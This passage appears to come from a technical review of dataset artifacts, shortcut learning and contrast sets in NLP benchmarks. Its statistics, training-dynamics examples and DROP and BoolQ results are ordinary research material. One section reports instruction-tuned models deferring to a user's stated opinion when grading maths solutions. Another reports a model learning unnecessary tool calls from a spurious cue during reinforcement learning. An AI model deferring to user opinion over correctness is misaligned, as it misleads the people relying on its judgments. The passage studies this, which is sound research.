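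Geva and colleagues tested whether a new writer's questions were just harder for the model. They held out each of the most active writers in turn, then moved 10% to 30% of that person's examples into the training set while keeping its size constant. If the questions were inherently hard, a few more examples should make little difference. Accuracy quickly rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so BERT had lacked exposure to the writer's habits. Accuracy barely changed on MultiNLI, and they suggest this is because MultiNLI is larger and its examples are spread more evenly across writers.

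### Skewed source texts

Some associations come from the material workers receive. Many SNLI captions describe photographs of dogs, and *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* gives this as the likely reason "cat" is a sign of contradiction. A worker who needs a false statement about a dog can replace the word "dog" with "cat".

Reviews can contain spurious associations before any annotator sees them. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, give the example of search engines that return favourable reviews for famous films. In a dataset collected this way, the word "Titanic" would predict praise, although naming the film does not express an opinion of it.

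### Language models as writers

Researchers increasingly use language models instead of crowd workers to write examples, but models have stock strategies too. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave SNLI's instructions to three models from 2023: GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. A BERT classifier given only the hypotheses reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the models' versions, compared with 72% on SNLI.

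The models' hypotheses were more repetitive than people's. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 pairs, and 92% of its hypotheses with "swimming" were contradictions. When Mistral used the capitalized word "There", the label was entailment 99% of the time, a pattern that resembles the sample sentence about animals outdoors. For each of the three models, a simple classifier using only ten words could label over 60% of the hypotheses correctly. On SNLI, such a classifier did barely better than always guessing the same label.

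Wrong labels don't explain these artifacts, which can be common even in a dataset with accurate labels. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source by hand and agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels and 93% of SNLI's.

### How a slight preference biases the data

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) describes the effect of all these habits with one simple model. Its ideal is a "competency problem", a task in which no single simple feature carries information about the label. If there are two labels, each word occurs equally often with both. In the model, writers depart from this ideal because they discard some examples more readily than others.

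Let x be a feature, such as the word "amazing" in a film review, and let the label y be 1 for a favourable review and 0 for an unfavourable one. The writer draws an example from the ideal distribution. If it has feature x and label 0, the writer discards it with probability r and draws again. The writer keeps every other example. Now take 200 draws that contain x:

1. In the ideal distribution, about 100 of them have label 1 and 100 have label 0.
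2. The writer keeps all 100 with label 1.
3. The writer keeps 100(1 − r) of those with label 0.
4. Among the examples that remain, the share with label 1 is

p(y = 1 | x) = 100 / (100 + 100(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

The replacement draws don't change this share, because the writer applies the same rule to them. The share also doesn't depend on how common x is. If r = 0, the share is 0.5. If the writer discards one in five examples of "amazing" with label 0 (r = 0.2), the share is 1/1.8, or about 0.556, and if the writer discards all of them (r = 1), it is 1. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the model approximates the result, not that people compose examples this way.

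More data from the same process does not remove the bias. Let p̂ be the proportion of label 1 in a sample of n examples with x. Its mean is p = 1/(2 − r) and its variance is p(1 − p)/n. For r = 0.2, p is about 0.556, and the standard deviation of p̂ falls from about 0.024 at n = 440 to 0.0024 at n = 44,000. As the dataset grows, p̂ converges to about 0.556 instead of the unbiased value of 0.5.

Using more writers may reduce artifacts if their preferences are unrelated, because one person's tend to offset another's. But the writers may all have read the same instructions or share the same social prejudices, and a larger group doesn't average out those influences.

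### A test for single words

The model leads to a standard statistical test of whether a feature departs from the ideal:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

p₀ is the proportion expected without bias, which is 1/2 for two labels and 1/3 for SNLI's three. The larger z is, the harder it is to explain the departure from p₀ by chance.

For the writer with r = 0.2, the numerator is about 0.056 and the denominator is 0.5/√n, so z is about 0.111√n. A one-sided test at the 1% level requires z above 2.33, which a typical sample reaches at about 440 occurrences of the word. But SNLI contains about 28,000 different words. If none of them were biased, a separate 1% test on each would still flag about 280. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 1% by the number of tests. This raises the threshold to about 4.96, so the same bias takes about 2,000 occurrences to detect.

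Earlier studies ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI). In a dataset with equally common labels, PMI depends only on p̂, so researchers had to choose a cutoff by hand to exclude rare words. The z-test also accounts for frequency. Suppose a word occurs ten times in SNLI, eight times with the same label. Its z is 3.1, which is not significant after the correction. A word that occurs 10,000 times, 40% of them with one label, has a z of 14.

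Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI and found many more associations than the older method would detect. The words with the highest z for the neutral label were "for" and "to", which workers need when they add a purpose. The word with the highest z for entailment was "there", which begins the sample sentence in the instructions.

They found far fewer significant words in a random quarter of SNLI, and they take this as support for their claim that larger datasets are more likely to have artifacts. That wording is a little misleading, because the bias in their statistical model is the same at every dataset size. A larger dataset makes the bias easier to detect and gives a model in training more examples from which to learn it.

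### What trained models learn from single words

To test whether models pick up these slight associations, Gardner and colleagues gave them inputs of a single word. Each word was the premise in one input and the hypothesis in another, with the other sentence left empty. They averaged the two probabilities the model gave the label being tested. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest, among words that occurred at least 20 times.

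Gardner and colleagues ran this probe on ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, after training it on SNLI. The model gave the high-z words 14.7 points more probability for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. For a RoBERTa model trained on RTE, another inference dataset, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. They think this is because RTE has about a hundredth as much data, but the two models also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size.

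They chose single words because replacing words inside real sentences would mostly produce nonsense. As they acknowledge, single-word inputs are very unnatural, and a model may treat a word differently in context. The probe shows which answer a model favors when it sees only that word, but not how often that preference determines its answer in context.

### Whether "amazing" is spurious

The z-test measures departures from an even split, but a departure is an artifact only if unbiased data would have been evenly split. Gardner and colleagues assume that it would. They argue that in language understanding, *all* correlations between single features and labels are spurious, including the one between "amazing" and praise. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can follow "not" or be sarcastic, and doesn't judge a review by that word alone. They accept that a program for sorting reviews should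 use the correlation, but they object to tests of understanding that reward it.

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue that "amazing" predicts praise because of what it means, while "cat" predicts contradiction only because of how people built SNLI. Most text leaves much of its context unstated, so readers need default meanings. A model that never learned that "amazing" is usually praise would lack knowledge that competent readers have.

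They also point out that the argument extends beyond single words. Suppose a training set has four reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are favourable, and "very bad" and "not good" are unfavourable. Every word occurs once with each label, so the data meet the definition of a competency problem. A model can still memorise the pairs, and if it has learned that "very good" means praise, it will misread "not very good". If context can also change the meaning of every pair, then pairs are spurious too, and the same reasoning applies to longer phrases until no combination of words predicts the label and the model has nothing left to learn.

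This is a strong objection to the claim as a definition of "spurious", but a weaker one to the claim as advice for test design, because a test can balance individual words across labels and still require plenty of understanding.

### Uninformative features and invariant labels

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) separates two ideas that people in the dispute tend to merge. A feature is *uninformative* on its own if knowing it doesn't change the probability of any label. A label is *invariant* to a feature if changing only that feature doesn't change the correct label, as in the causal test for spurious associations. Anyone can check informativeness by counting, but checking invariance requires a view about what makes the label correct.

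Eisenstein uses sentences made up of a food, a form of "was" or "was not", and an adjective, as in "The pizza was not too greasy". The label is the writer's opinion of the food. Suppose the writers like pizza, so 80% of the sentences about it are favourable, while 80% of those about sushi are unfavourable. The word "pizza" is then informative about the label, but the label is invariant to it, meaning that replacing "pizza" with "sushi" leaves the opinion unchanged.

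A word can also affect the label without predicting it on its own. Suppose "was delicious", "was not delicious", "was disappointing" and "was not disappointing" are equally common in a dataset. "Delicious" and "not" each occur equally often in favourable and unfavourable sentences, so neither is informative alone, but replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" or removing "not" reverses the opinion.

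| Feature | Predicts the label alone? | Does changing it change the label? |
|---|---|---|
| "Pizza", if the writers like pizza | Yes | No |
| "Amazing" in film reviews | Yes | Often |
| "Not" in the balanced sentences | No | Yes |

Full balance is very unlikely in real text. Suppose that 10% of favourable sentences and 10% of unfavourable ones contain a negation. Out of 100 favourable sentences about food, 90 contain "delicious" and 10 contain "not disappointing". Out of 100 unfavourable ones, 90 contain "disappointing" and 10 contain "not delicious". So 90 of the 100 sentences with "delicious" are favourable, although no writer discarded anything. A high z for "delicious" would reflect the rarity of negation. Eisenstein therefore thinks that Gardner and colleagues attribute such correlations too narrowly to annotator bias.

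One of their own results supports this. They used the z-test to check whether a verb and a preposition together predict which word a prepositional phrase modifies. "Have" with "of" was among the most predictive pairs. They used their knowledge of English to decide that this correlation was legitimate and not an artifact, because a phrase starting with "of" almost never modifies "have".

Eisenstein recommends focusing on features that predict the label even though changing them would not change it, such as actors' names in film reviews. These correlations are also the most likely to fail in other datasets. The word "pizza" might predict praise in one dataset but not in another whose reviewers dislike pizza, whereas "amazing" is unlikely to be an ordinary word of complaint in any dataset.

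This recommendation doesn't settle how to treat "not" in NLI, a well-known artifact, because adding or removing the word can change the correct label. Joshi and colleagues explain it as two associations. Negation can make a hypothesis contradict its premise, and workers also tend to use negation when they need a contradiction. Only the workers' preference is an artifact, but the z-test measures the two together.

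Joshi and colleagues describe such features with two probabilities. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that replacing the feature with something else that fits would change the label. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. Both probabilities are low for a director's name in a film review. "Not" in NLI is often necessary for a contradiction but rarely sufficient. They put word overlap in the same category as "not", because changing a shared word usually breaks an entailment, but high overlap doesn't guarantee one.

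A tester can replace a director's name and check that the model's prediction stays the same. This doesn't work for a necessary feature, because replacing it should change the prediction. The tester has to keep the feature and change its context, which can introduce new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa on two sets of non-entailments with high word overlap. It got 93.6% right on those from MultiNLI and 56.2% on those from HANS, which include constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as certain passives. Part of the low score on HANS may therefore come from unfamiliar grammar rather than a reliance on overlap.

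## Why training favours the shortcut

A dataset with artifacts usually still contains enough information for a model to learn the intended rule, but models often learn the shortcut anyway. A network can fit the shortcut sooner, and once it has, the examples the shortcut solves have little further effect on the weights.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 "when" questions by choosing between two phrases from the passage. In 90 passages, only the correct phrase is a date. In the other ten, both phrases are dates. The model has two weights, a for being a date and b for standing next to the event in the question. The correct phrase outscores the wrong one by a margin m:

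- one date: m = 3a + b
- two dates: m = b

The 3 reflects the assumption that the network picks up dates three times as strongly as a match between events. The probability of the correct answer is p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and the cross-entropy loss is −log p. With a learning rate of 1, each update changes a weight by the average of (1 − p) times that weight's coefficient in m.

Both weights start at 0, so p is 0.5 everywhere. The first update adds 0.9 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.35 to a and 0.5 to b. This raises p to 0.99 for passages with one date, but only to 0.62 for the others. The second update adds to b

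0.9 × 0.0105 + 0.1 × 0.378 ≈ 0.047

which is less than a tenth of the first. The 90 solved questions contribute about 0.009 of this, down from 0.45. The table compares this dataset with one that has the opposite proportions.

| Passages with one date | First change in b | Second change in b | Updates until p = 0.9 with two dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 0.50 | 0.047 | About 85 |
| 10 of 100 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 10 |

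Here the model does learn the harder rule, but late. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for this kind of delay, in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves that a stronger feature can permanently reduce a network's response to a weaker one. The theorem covers a very wide network trained to separate two classes, with a penalty on large weights. Let s₁ be the strength of the stronger feature, and z₂* the network's response to the weaker one at the end of training. If the two features are slightly coupled, dz₂*/ds₁² < 0, so strengthening the first feature reduces the final response to the second.

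The same paper demonstrates the effect with points on a plane. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes, a small network used only their horizontal position. Longer training, dropout and a different optimiser did not change this, but a penalty on large outputs did. This fits the explanation, because the penalty limits the network's response to the stronger feature and so allows its response to the weaker one to grow.

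### Paired questions from SQuAD

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, tested the idea on reading comprehension. They made two versions of each SQuAD question, a shortcut version and a challenging version that should require the model to recognise a paraphrase.

Their first dataset, QWM-Para, concerns the shortcut of matching the question word to a type of answer. They reworded questions that begin with "who", "when" or "where" by machine-translating them into German, then Chinese, then back into English. They discarded any question that still shared more than 25% of its content words with the answer sentence. Each remaining question has a challenging version, which keeps the whole passage, and a shortcut version, which omits the sentences with competing names, dates or places. For a question about when Luther graduated, the full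 passage gives both the year he entered university (1501) and the year he received his master's degree (1506), while the shortcut version keeps only the sentence about the degree.

The second dataset, SpM-Para, concerns word overlap. Lai and colleagues chose questions that share at least 75% of their content words with the answer sentence, and reworded that sentence in the same way. The challenging passage contains only the reworded sentence, while the shortcut passage also contains the original. QWM-Para has 7,072 pairs and SpM-Para has 8,514.

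They then varied the share of shortcut questions in the training set from 0% to 90%, with five runs for each setting. On the challenging questions in QWM-Para, the F1 score of BiDAF, the older reading system, fell from 69% to 55%. BERT scored higher overall but also got worse, and both models got worse on SpM-Para too. Scores on shortcut questions changed little. When more than 70% of the training questions were shortcut versions, BiDAF could no longer choose between Luther's two dates.

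The training set stayed the same size, so when 90% of the questions in QWM-Para were shortcut questions, only about 630 challenging ones remained, a tenth of the original number. Some of the fall may come from having fewer challenging questions to train on. The gradient account predicts that the shortcut questions themselves cause a further fall, but the comparison does not separate the two effects.

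To compare difficulty directly, Lai and colleagues trained BERT separately on the shortcut and challenging questions. On QWM-Para, BERT reached 90% F1 on its training data after 250 updates with shortcut questions and 350 with challenging ones. They also blocked some of the 768 units in BERT's last layer. With 96 units left, BERT could reach 91% on shortcut questions, but it needed 384 for challenging ones. Because the layers below kept their full size, this measures how much information the final step needs.

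As expected, the learning curves show models learning the shortcut first. When BiDAF was trained on 90% shortcut questions, its score on those questions rose sharply within about 300 updates and stayed near 85%, while its score on challenging questions barely moved for the next 800. With 10% shortcut questions, the gap between the two scores peaked at 27 points, then narrowed to 24 as the model improved on the challenging questions.

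A gap of 24 points after training mostly on challenging questions suggests that the challenging versions are harder for reasons besides the shortcut. Lai and colleagues checked 80 questions by hand and could answer 76. They attribute the four failures to bad paraphrases, and their counts imply that all four were among the 40 challenging questions. Six of the other 36 challenging questions did not require paraphrasing. The shortcut worked for 36 of the 40 shortcut questions.

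Back-translation matters most in SpM-Para, where the challenging passage has only the machine's wording of the answer. In one example, the question asks why "defections" occur, but the reworded passage explains what causes "errors", so a model has to match the two despite the translation mistake to answer correctly. Faulty items also take longer to fit, which could account for some of the extra updates. In QWM-Para, both versions use the same reworded question, but the shortcut passage is shorter and has fewer candidates, which would help any reader. None of these flaws explains why the score on a fixed set of challenging questions fell as the training mix changed.

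### Simplicity bias

Neural networks tend to fit simple rules first, which researchers call *simplicity bias*. Shah and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Either half was enough to determine the label, but the networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change them. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits this experiment and finds, by analysing the weights, that such networks do encode the photograph, so a network may retain information about a feature that has no effect on its answers.

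The bias also depends on the network's design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that changing the activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input, can steer a network towards using either half of a two-part image.

For text, the simple rules are often about single words. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how training unfolds, cites evidence that language models first learn how common each word is and then which word tends to follow which. It also cautions that networks' apparent preference for simple patterns may be a preference for frequent ones, since the frequent patterns in natural data are also the simple ones. Parity is at the other extreme from single-word rules. The label depends on whether an even or odd number of chosen features is present, so no single feature gives any information about it, as in a competency problem. *Sometimes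 less is more* (2026) describes parity as a standard hard case for gradient-based training.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn the preference into a prediction about dataset size. In their theory, a network behaves as if it chose the rule with the shortest total description:

cost = L + N × D

L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the rule predicts imperfectly. Suppose a shortcut has L = 1,000 and D = 0.3, and the intended rule has L = 5,000 and D = 0.1. The shortcut has the smaller total, L + ND, until N reaches 4,000/0.2 = 20,000. If fewer examples contradict the shortcut, so that the two values of D differ by only 0.02, it has the smaller total until N reaches 200,000.

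More data can therefore stop a model from relying on a shortcut if enough of the new examples contradict the shortcut, even though the added data doesn't weaken the artifact. The theory predicts that, with still more data, networks will also use complicated cues to where an example came from. Marty and colleagues found that networks switched features in the predicted order, but they tested this on coloured digits with watermarks, so the result may not carry over to text.

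### Which shortcut models prefer

Several shortcuts often work on the same question. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions that could be answered correctly using any of three shortcuts: looking in the first sentence, looking in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question, or returning the only phrase of the right type. They then tested the models on questions where only one of these shortcuts works.

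On both SQuAD and Natural Questions, the models did best where only the first-sentence rule worked, and they reached most of that score within the first several hundred updates. They had also partly learned the other two rules. Sen and Saffari's finding that BERT does almost as well on SQuAD when the sentences are shuffled may still be consistent with this, because their model was trained on ordinary SQuAD passages, many of which have the answer further down. A model may prefer a shortcut and still not use it much if the shortcut often fails on the training data.

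In multiple-choice questions, the shortcut that models relied on most changed during training. Shinoda and colleagues compared reliance on word overlap with reliance on the single option word most strongly associated with the label, which in the RACE dataset is "and". Models relied more on overlap early in training, but more on the word association by the end. The researchers suggest that this kind of network can compare words from the start but needs hundreds of updates to learn an association peculiar to one dataset.

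They also measured how easy each shortcut is to learn. They trained a model on growing portions of data where only one shortcut works, and added up the bits it needed to encode the answers in each following portion. A lower total means the shortcut is easier to learn. On Natural Questions, BERT needed 6,280 bits for the first-sentence rule, 12,240 for word overlap and 11,760 for answer type. The totals do not fully match the models' preferences, since RoBERTa needed fewer bits for word overlap than for position on SQuAD.

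Shinoda and colleagues varied the share of training questions that contradict a shortcut. Models scored equally well on questions where the shortcut works and questions where it fails when that share was 70% for the first-sentence rule, 80% for the word association and 90% for overlap in multiple choice. For answer type and word overlap in SQuAD, a gap remained at almost every share. They conclude that easier shortcuts require fewer counterexamples. They also note that Lovering and colleagues (2021) had found, in simple grammatical tasks, that cues which are easier to extract require more.

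Equal scores on examples where a shortcut works and examples where it fails are a doubtful sign that a model has dropped the shortcut. A "who" question is easier even for a careful reader when the passage mentions only one person, so the score gap for the answer-type shortcut might never close.

### Pretraining and rare counterexamples

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) traced RoBERTa's advantage over BERT on HANS, the challenge set for word overlap, to a small number of training examples in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise but does not follow from it. MultiNLI contains just 727 such pairs.

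| Model | Accuracy on MultiNLI | Accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT base | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT large | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa base | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

The large models have about three times as many parameters as the base models, and RoBERTa's pretraining used ten times as much text as BERT's. To see where the gains came from, Tu and colleagues removed training pairs that were not entailments, starting with those with the most word overlap. With 6.4% of the data removed, most pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random had no such effect. Pretraining therefore helped the models learn from a few counterexamples but did not teach them to avoid the shortcut without any.

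The rare examples also took longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Anyone who stops training when MultiNLI accuracy levels off would miss the later improvement on HANS.

The benefit depends on how hard the counterexamples are. Tu and colleagues also trained models to recognise paraphrases on Quora questions, which include 247 pairs with the same words but different meanings. On PAWS, a challenge set of such pairs, BERT large scored 40.1%, about the same as BERT without pretraining (40.6%), and RoBERTa base reached only 42.6%. Training directly on each challenge set quickly brought every model to 100% on HANS, but 90% on PAWS was hard to reach even with nearly 12,000 examples.

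### Shortcuts from fine-tuning and from earlier training

A modern language model may already rely on a shortcut before anyone fine-tunes it on a benchmark. Running the same test before and after fine-tuning can reveal this. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) did so in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, using six models of 1.5 to 12 billion parameters that were instruction-tuned (given extra training to follow requests).

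In the first task, the model judges whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and the shortcut cue is the user's stated opinion. In the second, it decides whether a biography describes an attorney or a paralegal, and the cue is gender. In the fine-tuning data, one value of the cue occurred in 95% of the examples with one label and 5% of those with the other. The test data reversed this link. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means the ranking is almost completely backwards.

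| Training | Maths grading | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.113 | 0.762 |
| Fine-tuning with the shortcut | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced data | 0.791 | 0.945 |

The models deferred to the user's opinion before any fine-tuning. When Matton and colleagues deleted the opinion, the untuned models' score rose from 0.113 to 0.619. The gender shortcut came mostly from fine-tuning. Averaging the untuned models' predictions over male and female versions of each biography raised their score only from 0.762 to 0.792. Balanced fine-tuning helped in both tasks, so training data can override a shortcut that a model already has.

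This comparison does not show whether the deference came from pretraining or from instruction tuning. Even a model that has not been fine-tuned may have seen a benchmark's training set in its earlier data. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) links one shortcut, an association between a question's grammatical form and its subject area, to a public collection of instruction data called FlanV2. For GPT-4o and Llama 4, the link is speculative because nobody outside the companies can confirm that these models were trained on FlanV2.

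Some shortcuts probably come from pretraining. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes models that go from the first item in a multi-hop question to the last without working out the one in between.

In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) subtracted a model's original weights from its fine-tuned ones, split the difference into components, and kept only the largest. On a dataset of online comments, this shrank the accuracy gap attributed to the shortcut by a factor of up to five and lowered accuracy by less than two points. They call the evidence preliminary, but it suggests that the weight changes encoding the shortcut are partly separate from those encoding the task.

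Fine-tuning on data with artifacts does not always lower accuracy. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, added artificial cues to 10% or 90% of the training data for Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. One cue was an irrelevant date in the correct answers to questions about a document. Accuracy often fell when more of the data contained the cue, but in some settings it stayed the same or rose.

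The training method mattered too. With several of the cues in document questions, models that learned to imitate correct answers scored about 40% to 48%, compared with 30% to 34% for models that learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Shuieh and colleagues suspect that comparing pairs makes models focus on any difference between the two answers, including a stray date. But in maths, the pairwise methods did better. Larger models may have been more robust overall, but the researchers call that result inconclusive.

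Models can also pick up a shortcut from examples in the prompt. *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents* (2025) summarises work by Tang and colleagues (2023) that found this. Prompting does not change the model's weights, so gradient starvation during fine-tuning cannot be the cause. New examples are enough to remove the cue.

### Reasoning models

Writing out intermediate steps gives a model more chance to use all the evidence, but it does not stop the model from favouring easy cues. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) compares four models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning switched on and off. In both modes, a source that described its methods plausibly influenced the models about equally whether its statistics were valid or impossible. The paper tests how models weigh sources, so it is weak evidence about extractive questions.

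Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, can also teach a shortcut. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a model learned to answer factual questions with a search tool and maths problems with code. During training, some factual questions contained a meaningless tag. When the tag later appeared in maths problems, unnecessary searches rose by about 20 points on one test set and 39 on another. A similar tag in the maths training problems had almost no effect on the use of code for factual questions. The model had improved steadily on factual questions during training but hardly at all on maths, so the tag became a cue only where using the tool was leading to more reward.

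## How contrast sets are built and what they show

A challenge set such as HANS tests one suspected shortcut on sentences written for that test. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, which start from a benchmark's own test examples. An expert edits an example slightly, usually to change the correct answer, and then checks whether the model's answer changes too. The edited example keeps most of the original wording and therefore most of its artifacts, so a model that relies on those artifacts will tend to repeat its old answer.

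### Pivots, contrast sets and consistency

Gardner and colleagues explain contrast sets with points on a plane. The true boundary between two classes winds, but the collected points have gaps between them, so a simple line can separate them by class. A random test split has the same gaps, so the simple line scores well on it. Filling every gap is usually impossible, but a tester can pick some of the test points and examine the area around each one.

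Each of these test points is a *pivot*. Let x be the pivot, let d(x, x′) be its distance from another input x′, and let y′ be the correct label of x′. The *local decision boundary* around x is the set of all nearby inputs with their correct labels:

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

Here ε sets how close an input must be to the pivot. "Boundary" usually means a dividing line, but a labelled neighbourhood also makes sense for text, which has no such line. The definition uses only the correct labels, not a model's predictions. A *contrast set* is any sample from this neighbourhood, though its writers mostly choose inputs whose label differs from the pivot's. *Contrast consistency* is the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every example right, including the pivot.

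Gardner and colleagues let experts judge which texts are close to the pivot and which of those to include. They don't give a formula for the distance between two texts.

Here is a small contrast set for the library that burned down, with the answers that three shortcuts would give.

| Passage | Question | Correct answer | First date | Latest date | Date beside "burned" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
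| "The library burned down in 1931. It opened in 1904." (pivot) | When did the library burn down? | 1931 | 1931 | 1931 | 1931 |
| Same as the pivot | When did the library open? | 1904 | 1931 | 1931 | 1931 |
| "The library opened in 1904. It burned down in 1931." | When did the library burn down? | 1931 | 1904 | 1931 | 1931 |
| "The library burned down in 1931. It reopened in 1934." | When did the library reopen? | 1934 | 1931 | 1934 | 1931 |

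All three shortcuts give the right answer on the pivot. A model that returns the latest date gets three of the four examples right, an accuracy of 75%, but still fails the set. A model could pass the set with another shortcut, finding the question's verb in the passage and returning the date beside it. To catch that shortcut, the writer would need to mention a second fire in the passage, with a sentence such as "The town hall burned down in 1904."

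### Editing DROP and other reading datasets

For DROP's questions on counting, sorting and arithmetic, Gardner and colleagues made three kinds of edit, each aimed at a pattern they had noticed.

Questions about American football often needed several reasoning steps, such as finding the difference in yards between a team's first and last touchdowns. Questions about wars and census results usually did not, so the editors added steps to those questions, following patterns common in the training data.

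Some edits inverted the meaning of a question by changing "shortest" to "longest" or "later" to "earlier". Others made a question ask for a list instead of a number, such as by changing "How many countries" to "Which countries". A model that answers "2" to most "How many" questions can't use that shortcut when the question asks for names.

A model can answer some questions about the order of events by returning whichever event the passage mentions first. To counter this shortcut, the editors changed the order of the events in the question, their order in the passage, or their dates. One question asks whether King Charles went first to Castile or to Barcelona. Moving Barcelona to the front of the passage leaves "Castile" correct, but the shortcut now returns "Barcelona". Swapping the dates of the two journeys makes "Barcelona" correct.

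The other datasets needed different edits. For Quoref, the editors inserted sentences between a name and the pronoun that stands for it, or asked for a person's nationality instead of the name. In ROPES, the system has to apply a background text about causes and effects to a new situation. An edit could reverse the background, so that a plant hormone stopped growth instead of causing it. In MC-TACO, the system has to judge which answers to a question about time are plausible. One passage describes a character as a dissolute alcoholic, which makes it likely that he drinks every other night. In the edited passage he keeps very healthy habits, so the same answer becomes unlikely.

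BoolQ's yes/no questions came from Google users, so they don't test a fixed list of skills, and the editors changed whatever they could. According to one passage, every US president since John Adams in 1800 has lived in the White House. The original question asks whether the president lives there. The editors changed it to ask whether George Washington did, which changes the answer from "yes" to "no".

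### Experts as writers and no model in the loop

Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators write its contrast sets, since they know best what it is supposed to test, and this is hard to explain to crowd workers. Language researchers who knew the datasets well wrote the paper's own contrast sets, and most of them were the datasets' original creators.

The researchers who wrote the contrast sets also did not check their edits against a model as they wrote. When writers have to produce questions that a model gets wrong, as they did for DROP, the dataset tends to reflect that model's weaknesses. Gardner and colleagues allow testing a few early edits on a model to see which kinds are worth the effort, but not while writing the set itself. This makes the low scores more informative, because nobody selected the edits for making a model fail.

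For most datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, or roughly 17 to 50 hours per thousand edits. DROP's 947 edits took about 16 hours. The 974 edits for ROPES took about 65 hours, or four minutes each, and edits for a sentence-parsing task took up to 15 minutes each. Editing at this rate takes little time compared with building a new dataset, but too much time to edit a whole training set.

Gardner and colleagues would prefer contrast sets to be released together with a new dataset. Their own came later, when they already knew how existing models behaved, and they acknowledge that such knowledge can influence the choice of edits.

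### Scores on five reading datasets

For each dataset, Gardner and colleagues tested one of the best models of the time, trained on the original training set. MTMSN is a system for DROP built on BERT, and XLNet-QA is built on XLNet, a pretrained model from the same period as RoBERTa.

| Dataset | Model | Edited examples | Contrast sets | Original test score | Score on edited examples | Consistency |
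|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | MTMSN | 947 | 623 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | XLNet-QA | 700 | 415 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | RoBERTa | 974 | 974 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | RoBERTa | 339 | 70 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | RoBERTa | 646 | 646 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The scores are F1 for DROP and Quoref, exact match for ROPES and MC-TACO, and accuracy for BoolQ. The consistency figures for DROP, Quoref and ROPES count an answer as correct if its F1 is above 0.8.

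Every model scored much lower on the edited examples, but reliance on shortcuts is only one possible cause. Some edits add a reasoning step, which makes a question harder even for a model that uses no shortcut. On DROP, however, MTMSN did best on those questions. In a sample of 100 edits, its F1 was 67.5% on questions with added steps, 53.2% on those with inverted meaning and 47.3% on those with reordered events. Reordering events tests most directly for the order-of-events shortcut, so the low score there suggests that the model was using it, though the sample included only 25 such questions.

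Consistency is hard to compare across datasets because larger sets are harder to pass, since a model fails a set if it makes a single mistake. A ROPES set has the original example and one edit, while a BoolQ set has almost five edits on average. If RoBERTa's mistakes on BoolQ had been spread at random, it would have passed only about 17% of the sets. It passed 59%, so its mistakes were concentrated in a minority of them. The margin of error on the 59% is about 12 points either way, because there were only 70 sets.

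### Whether people find the edited examples harder

If the edited examples were ambiguous or mislabelled, people would also do worse on them than on the originals. Gardner and colleagues checked this on four datasets by answering at least 100 original examples and one edited version of each. Nobody answered examples they had written themselves. In PERSPECTRUM, one of the four, the task is to decide whether a statement supports or opposes a claim.

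| Dataset | People, original | People, edited | Fall for people | Fall for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
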